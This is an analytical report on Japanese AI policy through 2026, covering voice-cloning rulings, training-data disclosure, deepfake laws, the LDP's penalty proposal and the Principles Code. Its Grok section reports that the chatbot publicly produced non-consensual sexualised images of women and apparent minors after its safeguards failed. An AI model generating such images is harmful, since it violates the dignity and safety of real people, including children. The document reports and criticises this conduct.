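On 30 September 2026, the same court ruled in a case closer to anime, though it was not about copyright. Kenjiro Tsuda, a voice actor known for *Jujutsu Kaisen*, had sued over a TikTok account that used an AI imitation of his baritone to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends and the paranormal. The defence argued that the voice merely sounded like his. The court held that using a voice with the obvious intention of exploiting its commercial appeal infringes the right of publicity, which lets well-known people control the commercial use of their identity.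 *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (Yamaguchi, 2026) describes the ruling as the first recognition in Japan of a right to one's voice.

Tsuda still lost the case. The court dismissed his demand for deletion because the account had closed, and *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed* (Amber V, 2026) adds that TikTok no longer had the videos on its servers. The ruling will help other actors more than it helped him. It is less useful to the owner of a drawn character, who must prove reliance on a particular work. Tsuda's claim depended instead on how the account had used his voice.

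### What rights holders want to know, and why companies withhold it

The most useful fact for the picture-book artist is whether her fox was in the training data. Without knowing that, she can only argue that the resemblance is too close to be chance. A Japanese court can order a company to produce documents, but she has to sue first, and she needs the information to decide whether suing is worthwhile.

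The lawyer Atsushi Okada, who also advised the LDP subcommittee, told the panel that if training remains a black box, rights holders cannot effectively enforce their claims, however carefully lawyers interpret the exceptions. He wanted outsiders to be able to tell whether a developer had used pirated copies, broken a contract, or ignored robots.txt, a file in which website owners tell automated programs which pages to leave alone. Japanese law does not automatically forbid all of these practices, but disclosure would at least expose the developer to criticism. Okada did not think Japan should impose a stricter legal duty straight away, but he wanted the options worked out in case the situation got worse. Fukui pointed out that website owners cannot name a developer's program in robots.txt if they do not know what it is called.

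A provider that knew about infringing clips and did nothing is much easier to hold responsible than one that blocked them promptly. Answers to Shiozaki's proposed questions about filters and deletions would therefore have provided evidence relevant to OpenAI's liability, even though he presented the questions as a matter for the government.

Some rights holders learn by accident that AI companies have acquired their works. Japanese publishers found out from an American court case in 2026 that a subsidiary of the Japanese book wholesaler Nippan had sold Japanese books to Anthropic from December 2024 to December 2025. *Japans Verleger fordern Buchgroßhändler zum Stopp der Verkäufe an Anthropic auf* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that publishers then demanded an end to the sales. The sales do not prove an infringement.

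Companies have reasons for not disclosing their training data. Yosuke Okada told the panel that developers often use large ready-made datasets and cannot realistically trace every item in them. Naoaki Okazaki, who builds language models at the Institute of Science Tokyo, explained that a model may learn from about 30 trillion words, with the same information appearing in many places, so nobody can say which source produced a given sentence. He feared that a law requiring developers to identify sources would slow research without bringing creators any money. These are strong objections to publishing a complete inventory of the data or paying each creator according to their work's influence on the output. They are weaker when an artist asks about one named character, because a developer may be able to search its data for that character without knowing how each picture shaped the model.

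Trade secrets are another concern, because carefully chosen data gives a developer an advantage. A detailed account of a model's filters would also help users get around them, and companies fear lawsuits. Koji Okumura, a copyright scholar at Keio University, observed that developers will disclose as little as possible if everyone treats disclosure as a way to help rights holders sue. He suggested designing disclosure mainly for customers, who want to know what is inside a model before they use it in their business. That might persuade more companies to cooperate, but a summary written to reassure customers could easily leave out the detail that the picture-book artist needs.

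Companies could answer officials in confidence, which would address much of the concern about trade secrets and is an argument for information requests over public disclosure. But the artist would gain less from confidential answers, because she would learn about her fox only if the officials asked the right question, the company answered truthfully, and the government then felt able to tell her. The Cabinet Office's draft code for generative AI companies instead asks them to follow its principles or explain why they do not.

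## Sexual deepfakes and the first tests of Article 16

Sexual deepfakes were already a concern when the Diet debated the AI Promotion Act. On 27 May 2025 Toshiko Takeya, a Komeito member of the upper house, asked whether the bill would help prevent AI-generated child pornography. Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister in charge, expected the government to use Article 16 where existing law was hard to apply and people's rights were at risk. Officials would investigate such cases and give guidance and advice, according to 国会まるごとナビ, a website on Diet debates.

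The committees that examined the bill asked for further measures in nonbinding resolutions, which accompany many Japanese bills. On 24 April, the lower house's Cabinet Committee had called for strict policing of deepfake pornography, especially images of children, along with protection for victims and more pressure on website operators to delete illegal material. On the day of Takeya's question, the upper house's Cabinet Committee added that the government should make it easier for victims to file criminal complaints. Both committees asked the government to study how to make these measures more effective and to act on the results.

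Both resolutions also asked for effective measures against businesses that do not follow official guidance or advice. The lower house committee limited its request to matters that could pose serious risks. The upper house committee dropped that limit and added foreign companies. Neither committee mentioned penalties, which the LDP proposed a year later, but both had already asked the government to address noncompliance.

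### The Cabinet Office's study of deepfake apps

The Cabinet Office presented its first research on the subject on 12 September 2025 and described it as a study under Article 16. Officials examined about 50 web apps reputed to make sexual deepfakes and found that only a few still could. The cloud companies hosting the others had suspended them or told their operators to switch off the function, because the apps broke the hosts' terms of service. The few that still worked could easily produce images that looked like real photographs.

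Software that people run on their own computers was harder to stop, because it keeps working once someone has downloaded it. The officials counted at least 10,000 downloadable programs for making images or video and confirmed that some could produce sexual deepfakes. The programs take more skill to install, but guides and videos explain how, and the officials concluded that junior high school students could do it.

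This limits what any penalty for ignoring officials could achieve. The Cabinet Office can write to a company that runs a web service, but when a teenager runs the program on a laptop, there is often no company to write to.

A non-profit group that supports victims told the officials that the targets had shifted from celebrities to ordinary people. The number of cases it knew of rose in March and April, probably because people were misusing photographs from school graduation albums. Most of the images circulate in closed online groups, and the officials acknowledged that they probably did not know the full extent of the problem.

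### Police figures on victims under 18

The National Police Agency first published figures on sexual deepfakes of minors in December 2025. Police had handled 79 cases from January to September, and more than half involved students from the victims' own schools, according to Jiji Press's *Over Half of Deepfakes with Under-18 Victims Made by Classmates* (2025).

The number then rose sharply. Tuoi Tre News' *Child sexual deepfakes more than double in Japan in 1st half* (2026), which carries another Jiji report, gives these totals:

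| Period | Cases police handled |
|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 60 |
| All of 2025 | 114 |
| January to June 2026 | 123 |

In the first half of 2026, 79 of the victims were in junior high school, 38 in high school and three in elementary school. In 83 cases, about two thirds, the suspects were students at the victim's school. In four cases, strangers had secretly photographed children in public and altered the pictures. By the end of June, police had referred two suspects to prosecutors, and other investigations were continuing.

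These are only the cases that reached the police, so they understate the problem. A girl whose picture circulates in a closed chat group may never learn of it, and the National Police Agency warned of hidden cases in February 2026. The increase is also hard to interpret. The count was roughly flat during 2025, with 60 cases in the first half and 54 in the second, and then more than doubled. Better and more accessible tools are a likely reason, but the agency had also planned flyers and school lectures, which may have led more victims to come forward. The figures do not identify the tools the suspects used, so they cannot show how much Grok contributed. They also leave out adults.

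### Which laws apply to a sexual deepfake

Japan has no general crime of making a sexual deepfake, and the Diet does not appear to have created one since its committees passed their resolutions. Police and victims use older laws, each with a different purpose.

| Law | What it covers | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Penal Code, defamation | Publicly damaging a real person's reputation, for example with a fake that viewers take for genuine | Prosecutors need a complaint from the victim; an obvious fake may not count |
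| Penal Code, obscenity | Distributing or publicly displaying sexually explicit images, real or generated | Protects public morals, not the person shown; does not cover making an image for oneself |
| 2014 law on private sexual images ("revenge porn") | Spreading intimate pictures of an identifiable person without consent | Written for photographs and film of the person, so a generated body probably falls outside it |
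| Child pornography law | Making, sharing or possessing sexual images of a real person under 18 | Does not cover invented children; a real face on an invented body raises doubts |
| Information Distribution Platform Act | Large platforms must accept removal requests and normally reply within a week | Does not generally oblige them to remove the image, and does not regulate the AI that made it |

Suppose a 15-year-old boy takes a classmate's picture from a graduation album, uses an app to make a nude image of her, and sends it to three friends. The child pornography law is the best route because it also covers sharing with a few people, but prosecutors would have to show that the image depicts the girl herself and not an imaginary body with her face. The obscenity provision fits poorly because he has not distributed the image to the public. Defamation is uncertain for the same reason, though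 a court might find that the friends were likely to pass the image on. The removal rules are of little use because no platform is displaying the image publicly.

If the boy were 13, he could not be punished, because criminal responsibility in Japan begins at 14. This limits what criminal law can do in practice, since so many suspects are schoolmates of junior high school pupils.

If the victim is instead a 25-year-old office worker and the sender is a colleague, the child pornography law does not apply, and the sender may have committed no crime unless he spreads the image more widely. She could still sue him for damages.

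Katsuhiko Takeda, secretary-general of the children's charity Child Fund Japan, criticised the restriction to real children in a June 2025 interview with the polling company Nippon Research Center. He argued that many other countries ban sexual images of children whether or not the child exists, and that generative AI has made it hard to tell whether the child is real. Opponents of a broader ban cite freedom of expression. Their objection is strongest for drawings of imaginary characters and much weaker for deepfakes of actual pupils, which plainly harm a real child and where the legal difficulty is mainly one of definition.

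### Grok in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and built into his social network X. In late December 2025, users began replying to other people's photographs with requests that Grok undress the person or put her in a bikini. Grok posted the results publicly on X. Users were therefore making the images on the same platform where they spread, a situation that the removal rules for platforms do not address.

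For *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the research group AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting them for content. In 53% of them, people wore very little, which is a wider category than nudity, and 81% of those people were women. About 2% of the images showed someone who looked under 18, and some showed children under five. The sample may include pictures that people requested of themselves. But 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to someone else's post, which fits AI Forensics' conclusion that men were mostly altering pictures of women without the women's consent.

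The OECD incident database entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) gives a larger estimate of around 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, of which about 23,000 probably showed minors. Both figures cover X as a whole, not Japan alone.

Japan's response became public on 16 January, when Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, told reporters that the Cabinet Office had asked X to improve Grok immediately. Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reports that X had not replied and that Onoda promised to examine every option, "including legal measures", if the situation did not improve.

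The Cabinet Office had also asked X to report how it planned to deal with the problem, according to a Kyodo story in Bernama's *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026). Kyodo mentioned no deadline. The government does not appear to have published a reply from X or announced a formal end to the inquiry.

### Was this the first use of the Act?

Some commentators have called the Grok case the Act's first enforcement. *Japan AI Regulation 2026*, a post on the blog of the technology company Tech Jack Solutions, is mostly wrong to describe it as the first time Japan publicly named a company under the Act.

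The Act contains no naming procedure, and officials had already used Article 16 for the deepfake study they presented four months earlier. The government had also complained publicly about OpenAI in October 2025, though it may not have relied on the Act. Kyodo reported only that Onoda's statement was the first disclosure of how Japan was responding to Grok.

It is unclear whether the January request was a formal use of Article 16. Asking a company for its plans fits the article's provision on collecting information about harm to people's rights. But Kyodo reported that the government might issue guidance under the Act if X did not improve, which suggests that officials saw the request as a step before using their guidance powers.

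Onoda's statement put X's name in the news, so the company faced some of the publicity that a power to name companies would bring. She could name X without special authority because anyone using X could see the problem.

### Why X changed Grok

xAI announced the main changes on Wednesday 14 January. It had blocked Grok's account on X from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", for paying subscribers as well as everyone else, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X also promised to block the creation of images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only in places where such images are illegal.

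One could read this as a success for Japan's voluntary approach, since the Cabinet Office asked for improvements and X made some. It sent the request before Onoda spoke on 16 January, so X may have had the request when it announced the changes. X also has a commercial reason to satisfy the government, because it has tens of millions of users in Japan, according to Kyodo.

The order of events points more strongly to pressure from outside Japan. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had made "urgent contact" with X by 5 January and asked how it was meeting its legal duties, according to Reuters' *UK demands answers from Grok over AI misuse* (2026). By 12 January, Indonesia had blocked Grok and summoned X's officials, according to the Asia News Network (2026). Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026) reports that Malaysia and the Philippines also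 restricted access. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reports that California was investigating whether the images broke state law.

The European Commission threatened to use the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X if its promised changes to Grok did not work (Foo (2026), in *EU will carefully assess X's promised changes to Grok, spokesperson says*). The law allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

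X executives met Ireland's AI minister and told her that they had disabled Grok "from removing or reducing clothing on individuals worldwide", according to Bernama's *Irish AI Minister Voices Concerns About X's Grok Tool* (2026). But X had still not answered Japan's Cabinet Office two days after announcing the changes. People in Japan apparently benefited from a worldwide change that X had discussed with other governments.

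The additional block depended on local law, which may have left Japan with less protection. An image of an adult in a bikini is unlikely to be obscene under the Penal Code, and the law on private sexual images probably does not cover AI-generated ones. If X considered such images legal in Japan, it had no reason to extend the block there. A clear ban on making sexualised images of real people without consent might have done more to protect Japanese women than a power to demand reports.

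The effect of public opinion is harder to separate from that of government pressure, because outrage among users also moved governments to act. But X clearly began to respond before Japan's request became public. By 2 January Grok's account had posted an admission of lapses in its safeguards, and in the week before the 14 January announcement the company placed some limits on image generation.

The case is weak evidence that a Japanese government request works without a penalty. The Cabinet Office wanted better safeguards and a report from X. X improved its safeguards, probably for other reasons, but two days later the Cabinet Office still had no report.

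The case doesn't clearly support penalties either. Britain and the EU could already impose large fines, and users made the images anyway. Indonesia got X's attention by blocking the service. Enforcement also lagged behind the harm, which peaked within about two weeks. The European Commission opened a formal inquiry only on 26 January, according to Rankin's *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images made by Grok* (2026). The US states of Virginia and Oregon have also sued X's parent company, SpaceX, over such images, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*.

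A report order with a deadline would have required X to explain which safeguards had failed, whether the fixes applied in Japan and what it had done about existing images. Officials could have checked some of this by testing Grok themselves, but they could not have seen the company's records of complaints and deletions.

The government's expert advisers disagreed about what to do next. At a meeting of the AI strategy panel on 9 April 2026, the law professor Naoto Ikegai pointed out that companies give information under Article 16 only voluntarily, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. He wanted more effective guidance and advice as society comes to depend on AI, and continued improvement of the Act. The lawyer Atsushi Okada, speaking mainly about copyright, urged officials to use their existing powers of investigation quickly against malicious infringements.

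## The April 2026 recommendation and its reasoning

Two weeks after that meeting, the LDP subcommittee finished AI White Paper 2.0, which recommended that the Cabinet Office immediately use Article 16 more actively and look for ways to make it more effective, including penalties.

### The wording of the penalty proposal

The party asked the Cabinet Office to consider "more effective and appropriate measures, including penalties" for bad-faith operators that ignore Article 16 requests. This wording is from the recommendation's provisional English edition. The Japanese text, which prevails if the two differ, has the same sentence.

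A company would therefore risk a penalty for ignoring the Cabinet Office, but not merely for making a sexual deepfake or copying an anime character. The party listed deepfakes and copyright as existing problems a page earlier but did not mention them in the paragraph. It justified the penalties mainly by the need for information in emergencies and in situations that could seriously affect people's rights, the economy or society.

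The words "request" (*yōsei*) and "bad-faith" (*akushitsu*) are vague, which makes it hard to tell which companies the proposal would cover. The party wrote that information requests "in particular" needed strengthening, which suggests that it also had other requests in mind, such as a request to change a product. Japanese officials often use "bad-faith" for serious or deliberate misconduct. The sentence could mean that every company that fails to comply acts in bad faith, or that only the worst of them should face penalties.

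| What the company does | Penalty under the LDP proposal? |
|---|---|
| Its image generator produces sexual deepfakes, but it answers every official letter | No |
| It never replies to a question about its safeguards | Probably |
| It replies with a sales brochure | Unclear |
| It refuses to reply because the answer would reveal trade secrets | Depends on the meaning of "bad-faith" |
| It answers fully but ignores advice to add a filter | Depends on whether a "request" includes advice |

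The last case matters most because, if the penalty covered advice as well as questions, officials could use it to decide how a product works. The Diet would also have to reconcile such a penalty with the rule that administrative guidance is voluntary.

The party did not specify the type or amount of the penalty, or set a deadline. Elsewhere in the paper it was more specific, asking the education ministry to train 3,000 teachers to use AI that summer and the government to seek to host an AI summit in fiscal 2028. The party's Japanese slides from April, like the English ones, leave out the word "penalties". The press was already reporting the idea on 23 April, so the omission suggests that the subcommittee did not consider penalties one of its main messages.

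### Questions about copied characters

The party made a more immediate proposal in the chapter on creative work. If a company's AI service frequently generates infringing material, the Cabinet Office would ask the company for an explanation. Depending on the answers, officials would then give guidance or advice, or take other measures under the AI Promotion Act.

The two language versions differ on what officials would ask for. In the English edition, officials would ask the company to take measures to prevent similar outputs and to provide explanations and reports. The Japanese edition more naturally means that they would ask the company to explain its preventive measures and training data, and to report what it had done about the problem. Asia Today read the proposal the second way. The difference matters because a penalty for not explaining a filter would only force a company to give information,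 while a penalty for not installing one would regulate the product itself.

This chapter does not mention penalties, but its recommendation would work together with the penalty proposed in the next chapter. For example, officials would ask the developer of a video generator how its filters work. They would give it guidance if it answered, and it could face the penalty if it ignored them.

The party did not define "frequently", though the condition has some basis in the 2024 copyright guidance, under which frequency also matters. But the Cabinet Office would have to judge that outputs infringe copyright before any court had done so. This is fairly easy for clips of a world-famous hero but much harder for the little-known picture book with the fox, because officials would first have to learn that the book exists.

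The party also did not ask officials to pass companies' answers on to rights holders, so the artist might still not learn whether a developer had used her work. It offered rights holders other help, including model contracts and research on how to divide licence payments. It also asked ministries to publicise that an AI imitation of a performer's voice can infringe the right of publicity. The Tokyo court accepted this in Tsuda's case about five months later.

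### Safety reports, AISI and more staff

The party wanted the Cabinet Office to keep studying whether companies that develop or provide AI of particular importance as social infrastructure should report on their safety arrangements. The idea comes from the volunteers' 2024 draft, but that draft proposed selecting developers by the scale or purpose of their models. The newer wording might cover a modest system that handles hospital admissions across the country but not a much larger model that few people in Japan use.

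In an urgent proposal of December 2025, the subcommittee asked the government to turn AISI into a body that developers around the world would commission to test frontier models before release, and to increase its staff from 30 to 60 as a first step. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi set a higher goal of 200, about the size of Britain's equivalent, according to the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*. In the white paper, the party again used the British institute as its benchmark and asked for salaries high enough to attract experts from Japan and abroad.

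The party also wanted the government to more than double the staff of the Cabinet Office's AI policy office, which acts as secretariat to the AI Strategic Headquarters. In the English edition, the party linked this increase to the Act's "enforcement function," but the Japanese word, *shikō*, means putting a law into effect, which covers much more than punishing violations.

These proposals may matter more than the penalty, because a penalty for false answers would achieve little if nobody in the government could recognise them. A developer could answer a question about training data with thousands of pages, and officials without engineers to help them could not tell whether the answer was complete or true.

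### Penalties in a paper about using more AI

The party's main aim was to speed up the use of AI. It called for an "AI-driven nation" and complained that Japanese schools ranked 54th out of 55 in an international comparison of AI use. It cited a 2026 budget of ¥387.3 billion for AI models for robots and asked for about ¥1 trillion over five years for AI-driven research. Other proposals covered self-driving cars, small businesses and the armed forces.

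The party linked enforcement to this aim by arguing that people and companies will use powerful AI with confidence only if the country combines sound rules, technical checks and user education. But the government had also cited trust in 2025, when it proposed the Act without penalties, so this argument does not explain why the party now wanted penalties.

The party's views on when to legislate explain more. In the summary of its 2024 white paper, it favored relying mainly on voluntary action, with as little hard law as possible. By 2026 it wanted the Diet to keep updating the law without waiting for a serious accident. Japanese lawmakers normally look for "legislative facts", meaning evidence that a new law is necessary, but the party thought AI was developing too fast to wait until people had been harmed.

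That is a good argument for preparing for rare disasters, but a less convincing one for penalizing companies that don't answer information requests, because evidence about their responses is easy to collect without anyone getting hurt. The Cabinet Office could publish how many requests it had sent, how many companies had replied and how useful the replies were, but the party cited no such figures.

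The LDP had a better reason for its recommendation, which was Japan's dependence on models developed by others. The party wanted Japanese companies to concentrate on robots and on AI for particular industries, and it acknowledged that these products would depend on underlying models whose safety Japan also had to ensure. If a fault in an American model stopped machines in Japanese factories, officials would need information from its developer.

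### Testing the argument

The case for penalties depends on four claims:

- Officials must learn the facts as soon as an AI problem begins.
- Some companies will not provide those facts voluntarily.
- The threat of a penalty would make these companies answer.
- Japan must not know less in an emergency than the United States, Europe and China.

The party said that officials need early knowledge and that Japan must not fall behind other countries. It largely assumed that some companies refuse and that penalties would change their behaviour.

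Officials benefit from learning about problems early, and companies hold some facts that nobody else has, such as records of complaints. But a penalty for ignoring requests works slowly, because officials must notice the problem, write to the right company, wait for a deadline to pass and then begin proceedings that the company can contest. The harm from Grok peaked within about two weeks, probably before any penalty could have taken effect.

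The threat of penalties could still help in advance, because a company that knows it must answer officials' questions has a reason to keep good records and appoint a contact in Japan. Penalties would also help investigators establish afterwards what had gone wrong. A duty to report serious incidents unprompted would give better early warning, though, because officials cannot ask about a fault they have not heard of. Safety reports might have come closer to such a duty, but the party proposed only to study them further.

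The party's own examples of cyber risk show how much some developers disclose voluntarily. The party cited Anthropic's announcement in November 2025 that it had stopped a spying operation in which AI carried out most of the attack. It also cited Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find large numbers of unknown software flaws and had been withheld from general release. The party responded by asking the National Cybersecurity Office to study developers' published safety documents, and it did not connect these cases with penalties. However, voluntary disclosure lets the company decide when to disclose, which is a weakness in an emergency.

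The LDP named no company that had refused an information request. It said requests from the government and the party had led to some improvement by foreign companies. TikTok's Japanese arm had briefed the subcommittee.

X restricted Grok in January but had not answered the Cabinet Office two days later. Such a change does not show that penalties are unnecessary, because a company can improve its product without explaining anything. But a single late reply is weak evidence for a new penal provision, and the party would have had a stronger case if it had shown that companies repeatedly failed to answer questions.

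Some academics preferred to give companies incentives to be transparent. In January 2026, Kudo, Jitsuzumi and Ema argued in *透明性を起点としたAIの適正性確保に向けた提言* that major countries disagree too much about AI regulation for their laws to converge soon. They recommended that the government encourage companies to publish voluntary transparency reports, including under the Hiroshima AI Process. Investors can add pressure, and the paper cites a rise in shareholder proposals on AI transparency since 2023.

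Such incentives suit companies that depend on shareholders or cautious business customers. They do little to influence the anonymous operator of an app that generates fake nude images from photographs, because its customers do not care about transparency reports. That operator is also the hardest to penalise, since officials may not know who or where it is. Penalties would have the most effect on companies between these extremes, which have a business to protect in Japan but would rather not answer officials' questions.

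Whether penalties would get companies to answer depends heavily on details that the party left open. Japanese fines for refusing to report are often small. Under the data protection law, for example, a business that failed to report to the regulator could be fined up to ¥500,000, a trivial sum for a large AI developer. Even a small fine can damage a company's reputation, but some companies would accept that damage to protect a trade secret or avoid giving evidence to people who might sue them. A foreign company might also doubt that Japan could collect the fine.

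Penalties can also make answers worse. Engineers who now explain a problem informally might leave the reply to lawyers, who would disclose only what the law required. But a legal duty can help a company that wants to cooperate, because confidentiality agreements often allow disclosures that the law requires. Managers in Tokyo would also find it easier to persuade a head office abroad to release information if refusing were illegal.

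The party claimed that the United States, Europe and China have broad powers under AI-related laws. The volunteers' draft had compared the same three in 2024. The volunteers noted that the EU's AI Act would allow fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and that the American presidential order of October 2023 bound only federal agencies and set no penalties for private companies. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the party itself described the United States as deregulating AI in the opening chapter of its 2026 white paper. The comparison therefore fits Europe and China better than the United States.

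Many of the leading developers are based in the United States and deal regularly with its officials, which gives the American government an advantage that a Japanese penalty cannot remove. In an emergency, an American company would probably still contact the American government first, though a penalty might keep it from answering Japan's questions last. Agreements that let AISI test models before release could do more, because its staff would already know the model and the people responsible for it when something went wrong.

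The party made a reasonable case for a narrow duty to answer questions about serious incidents, but it did not show that Japan needed penalties for ignoring every kind of request.

### Reactions in spring 2026

Asia Today's report of 23 April quotes no company, rights holder or opposition politician. Some coverage made the proposal sound tougher than it was. CoinGeek's *Japan weighs strict AI rules as copyright fears mount* described penalties for companies that fail to follow guidelines under the Act. Those guidelines come under Article 13 and are non-binding. Punishing companies for ignoring them would make them legally binding, which the party had not proposed.

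The groups most affected had set out their views on other occasions, though not in response to the white paper. Those views show where each group was likely to agree or object.

On 16 April, shortly before it finished, the subcommittee heard from rights holders: an association that licenses academic works, the publishing platform note, and groups concerned about AI-generated voices. Publishers and studios had asked for much more than answers to officials' questions. CODA, for example, had demanded that OpenAI not train on its members' works without permission, but the LDP's penalty would not restrict such training.

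The party replied that rights holders should make fuller use of lawsuits and licences. It warned that a permanent conflict between copyright owners and AI companies would hollow out both industries in Japan. Lawsuits and licences are a fair answer to infringing clips, which copyright law already covers. They help less when an artist objects to AI training on her work, because Article 30-4 usually allows it and she has no infringement to sue over.

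Businesses disagreed about compulsory powers in the 2025 consultation, and even Yayoi, which accepted them, wanted them only for grave cases. The LDP mentioned serious situations but did not clearly limit penalties to them, so a small company could still fear punishment for mishandling a routine letter. The government could address much of this objection by limiting penalties to serious incidents and giving companies a warning and time to reply.

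The lawyers Okada and Tonomura were already advising the subcommittee, so they were hardly independent critics. Takafumi Ochiai, a lawyer who had briefed the subcommittee in March, joined six other members of the government's regulatory reform council in an opinion dated 29 June 2026. They supported new or stricter rules where the risks justified them, and firmer enforcement so that competitors face the same conditions. On this view, a company that answers officials should not lose out to one that ignores them. But the seven also wanted companies to be able to predict how the law would apply to them, which an undefined term such as "bad-faith operator" makes difficult.

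Opposition parties had reason to support some enforcement, since Diet committees that include their members had asked in 2025 for effective measures against businesses that ignore guidance. The Communist Party wanted to go further than the LDP. In August 2026 its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, attacked the government's draft principles for generative AI companies for having neither legal force nor penalties, and accused the government of leaving rights holders behind. The LDP's proposal would not have resolved that complaint, because a company could ignore the principles and still avoid a penalty by replying to the Cabinet Office.

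## What the government did first, May to October 2026

The government adopted the principles without adding legal force or penalties, five days after *Shimbun Akahata* complained that they lacked both. Kimi Onoda, also the minister for intellectual property strategy, announced the final text, the Principles Code, on 25 August 2026. Companies that accept all or part of it notify the government and publish an outline of the data and methods behind their AI, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*.

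The government had prepared for the code in its Intellectual Property Strategic Program, an annual plan published in June. *Japan's 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (Sekiguchi, 2026) reports that the program also set up work on stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights. That work relates to the LDP's complaint that Japanese rights holders seldom sue. A group of illustrators could share the cost of a lawsuit, and stronger remedies could make winning more worthwhile, but neither change would help officials whose own letters go unanswered.

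### What the code asks companies to disclose

The code came from the panel whose members had doubted OpenAI's changes to Sora 2 in October 2025. It uses a "comply or explain" method, which the government borrowed from codes of conduct for institutional investors.

The Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public, including foreign companies whose services people in Japan can use. It leaves out pure researchers, contractors who build only part of a system, and organisations that train a system on their own data for their own limited use. It also leaves out systems that are very unlikely to infringe rights, such as those that almost always produce only statistics.

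The three principles differ in who gets the information and what they must do to get it:

| Principle | Who gets the information | What the company discloses | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone, through the company's website | An outline of its models, training data, crawlers and safeguards for intellectual property | None |
| 2 | Rights holders who have begun or are preparing legal proceedings, and their lawyers | Whether its training data includes particular web addresses | Give the addresses and the grounds for asking; promise to use the answer only for the stated purpose |
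| 3 | Users who have made something with the AI and found similar content online | Whether its training data includes the addresses of that content | Supply the output, the prompt and the addresses; promise not to use the answer in legal proceedings |

In the public outline, a company names its models and its crawlers, the programs that collect material from websites. It also describes the kinds of data it used, including data obtained from others and AI-generated data. It reports whether it respects paywalls and robots.txt, avoids pirate sites, keeps training logs, blocks infringing output and gives creators someone to contact. Publishing the crawlers' names would solve the problem that the lawyer Kensaku Fukui had raised about robots.txt.

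But an artist will rarely be able to tell from an outline whether a model was trained on her work. Suppose the picture-book artist had posted some pages with her fox on her website before the advertising agency's image appeared. She could send the developer the address of those pages and ask whether its training data included them. She would need to be preparing legal action but would not have to sue first, which improves on her earlier position. A yes would help her prove that the AI's fox relied on hers.

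The answer might still be vague. In the Cabinet Office's example, a creator asks whether the developer's crawler covered the website's domain, so she might learn that the crawler visited her site but not whether it copied the fox. She also has to supply the address, so if a stranger had scanned her book and uploaded it to a pirate site, she would have to find that page before she could ask about it. The developer only has to check information it can easily access.

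The agency could make its own request to find out whether the image was safe to publish, but it would have to promise not to use the answer in court. If the developer replied that the artist's pages were not in the data, the agency could not cite that reply as evidence that the resemblance was a coincidence.

Companies may charge a fee or limit the number of requests, as long as this does not discourage people from asking. The code sets no deadline for answers. It also does not require companies to reveal trade secrets or sensitive security information, although they should consider such requests in good faith before refusing. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*, a Kyodo story about the near-final draft, says this exception is meant to keep companies from becoming too cautious. In 2025, the study group had given much the same reason for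 avoiding penalties.

### What happens when a company declines

A company that declines to follow a principle has to explain why. It cannot simply point to its terms of service, and if it has not yet set up a way to handle requests, it should say when it will. It can explain that disclosure is technically impossible, as long as it gives reasons. The Cabinet Office also drafted sample answers. In one, a company withholds the name of a business that licensed technology to it because their contract is confidential and the information is central to its business.

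Nobody in government judges whether a company's explanation is good enough. According to the filing form, the Cabinet Office checks only that the company is operating and has published the required information, then adds the company to a public list. It doesn't compare the disclosures with the code or answer other people's questions about them. The code also discourages people from criticising a company immediately just because it has left something out.

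The government is relying instead on customers to favour companies that disclose more. This could work for a business buying AI software, which can compare suppliers and ask its lawyers to read their disclosures. Disclosure is less likely to influence someone who wants to make a funny clip of a manga hero. A company that never accepts the code does not have to explain anything.

The public consultation on the draft, held from December 2025 to January 2026, drew 2,161 comments, 99 of them from organisations. The Cabinet Office summarised the main ones in April. Some wanted binding rules from the start. Others accepted a voluntary code but wanted the government to consider legislation if a certain number of companies did not follow it. One commenter argued that even limited disclosure deters misconduct.

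The AI company ABEJA objected on behalf of itself and ten other Japanese firms. In a statement on the Cabinet Office's website, its lawyer Naohiro Furukawa argued that the draft did not match the EU's AI Act, which has no equivalent of the individual requests from rights holders and users. These requests serve a need that a general outline leaves unmet, but they also give companies that sell in several countries an extra procedure to run for Japan alone.

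Officials revised the draft before the panel met on 18 August. They changed its references to the EU law partly because the code was only soft law, according to the minutes (内閣官房, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）*, 2026). Two days after the meeting, the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, welcomed the much narrower range of companies covered and the explicit statement that the code was not binding. The revisions gave the software industry part of what it wanted but did not include the binding rules that others had requested.

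### The first companies to sign up

The Cabinet Office began accepting filings on 26 October. *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that five companies filed that day: Google, ABEJA, SB Intuitions, Truth-Science and By My Side Labs. OpenAI and ByteDance, whose video generators had caused the trouble over anime, were not among them. It is hard to judge eventual participation from one day's filings, especially as the office warned that new names could take time to appear.

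The responses to individual requests are more revealing:

| Company | Will it say whether a web address was in its training data? | Reason or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No | It has no reliable way to tell outsiders, and disclosure could expose trade secrets or security information |
| ABEJA | No | It does not hold the web addresses from which its training data came |
| SB Intuitions | Yes, to rights holders and users | It will answer as far as it considers reasonable, given the records it keeps |

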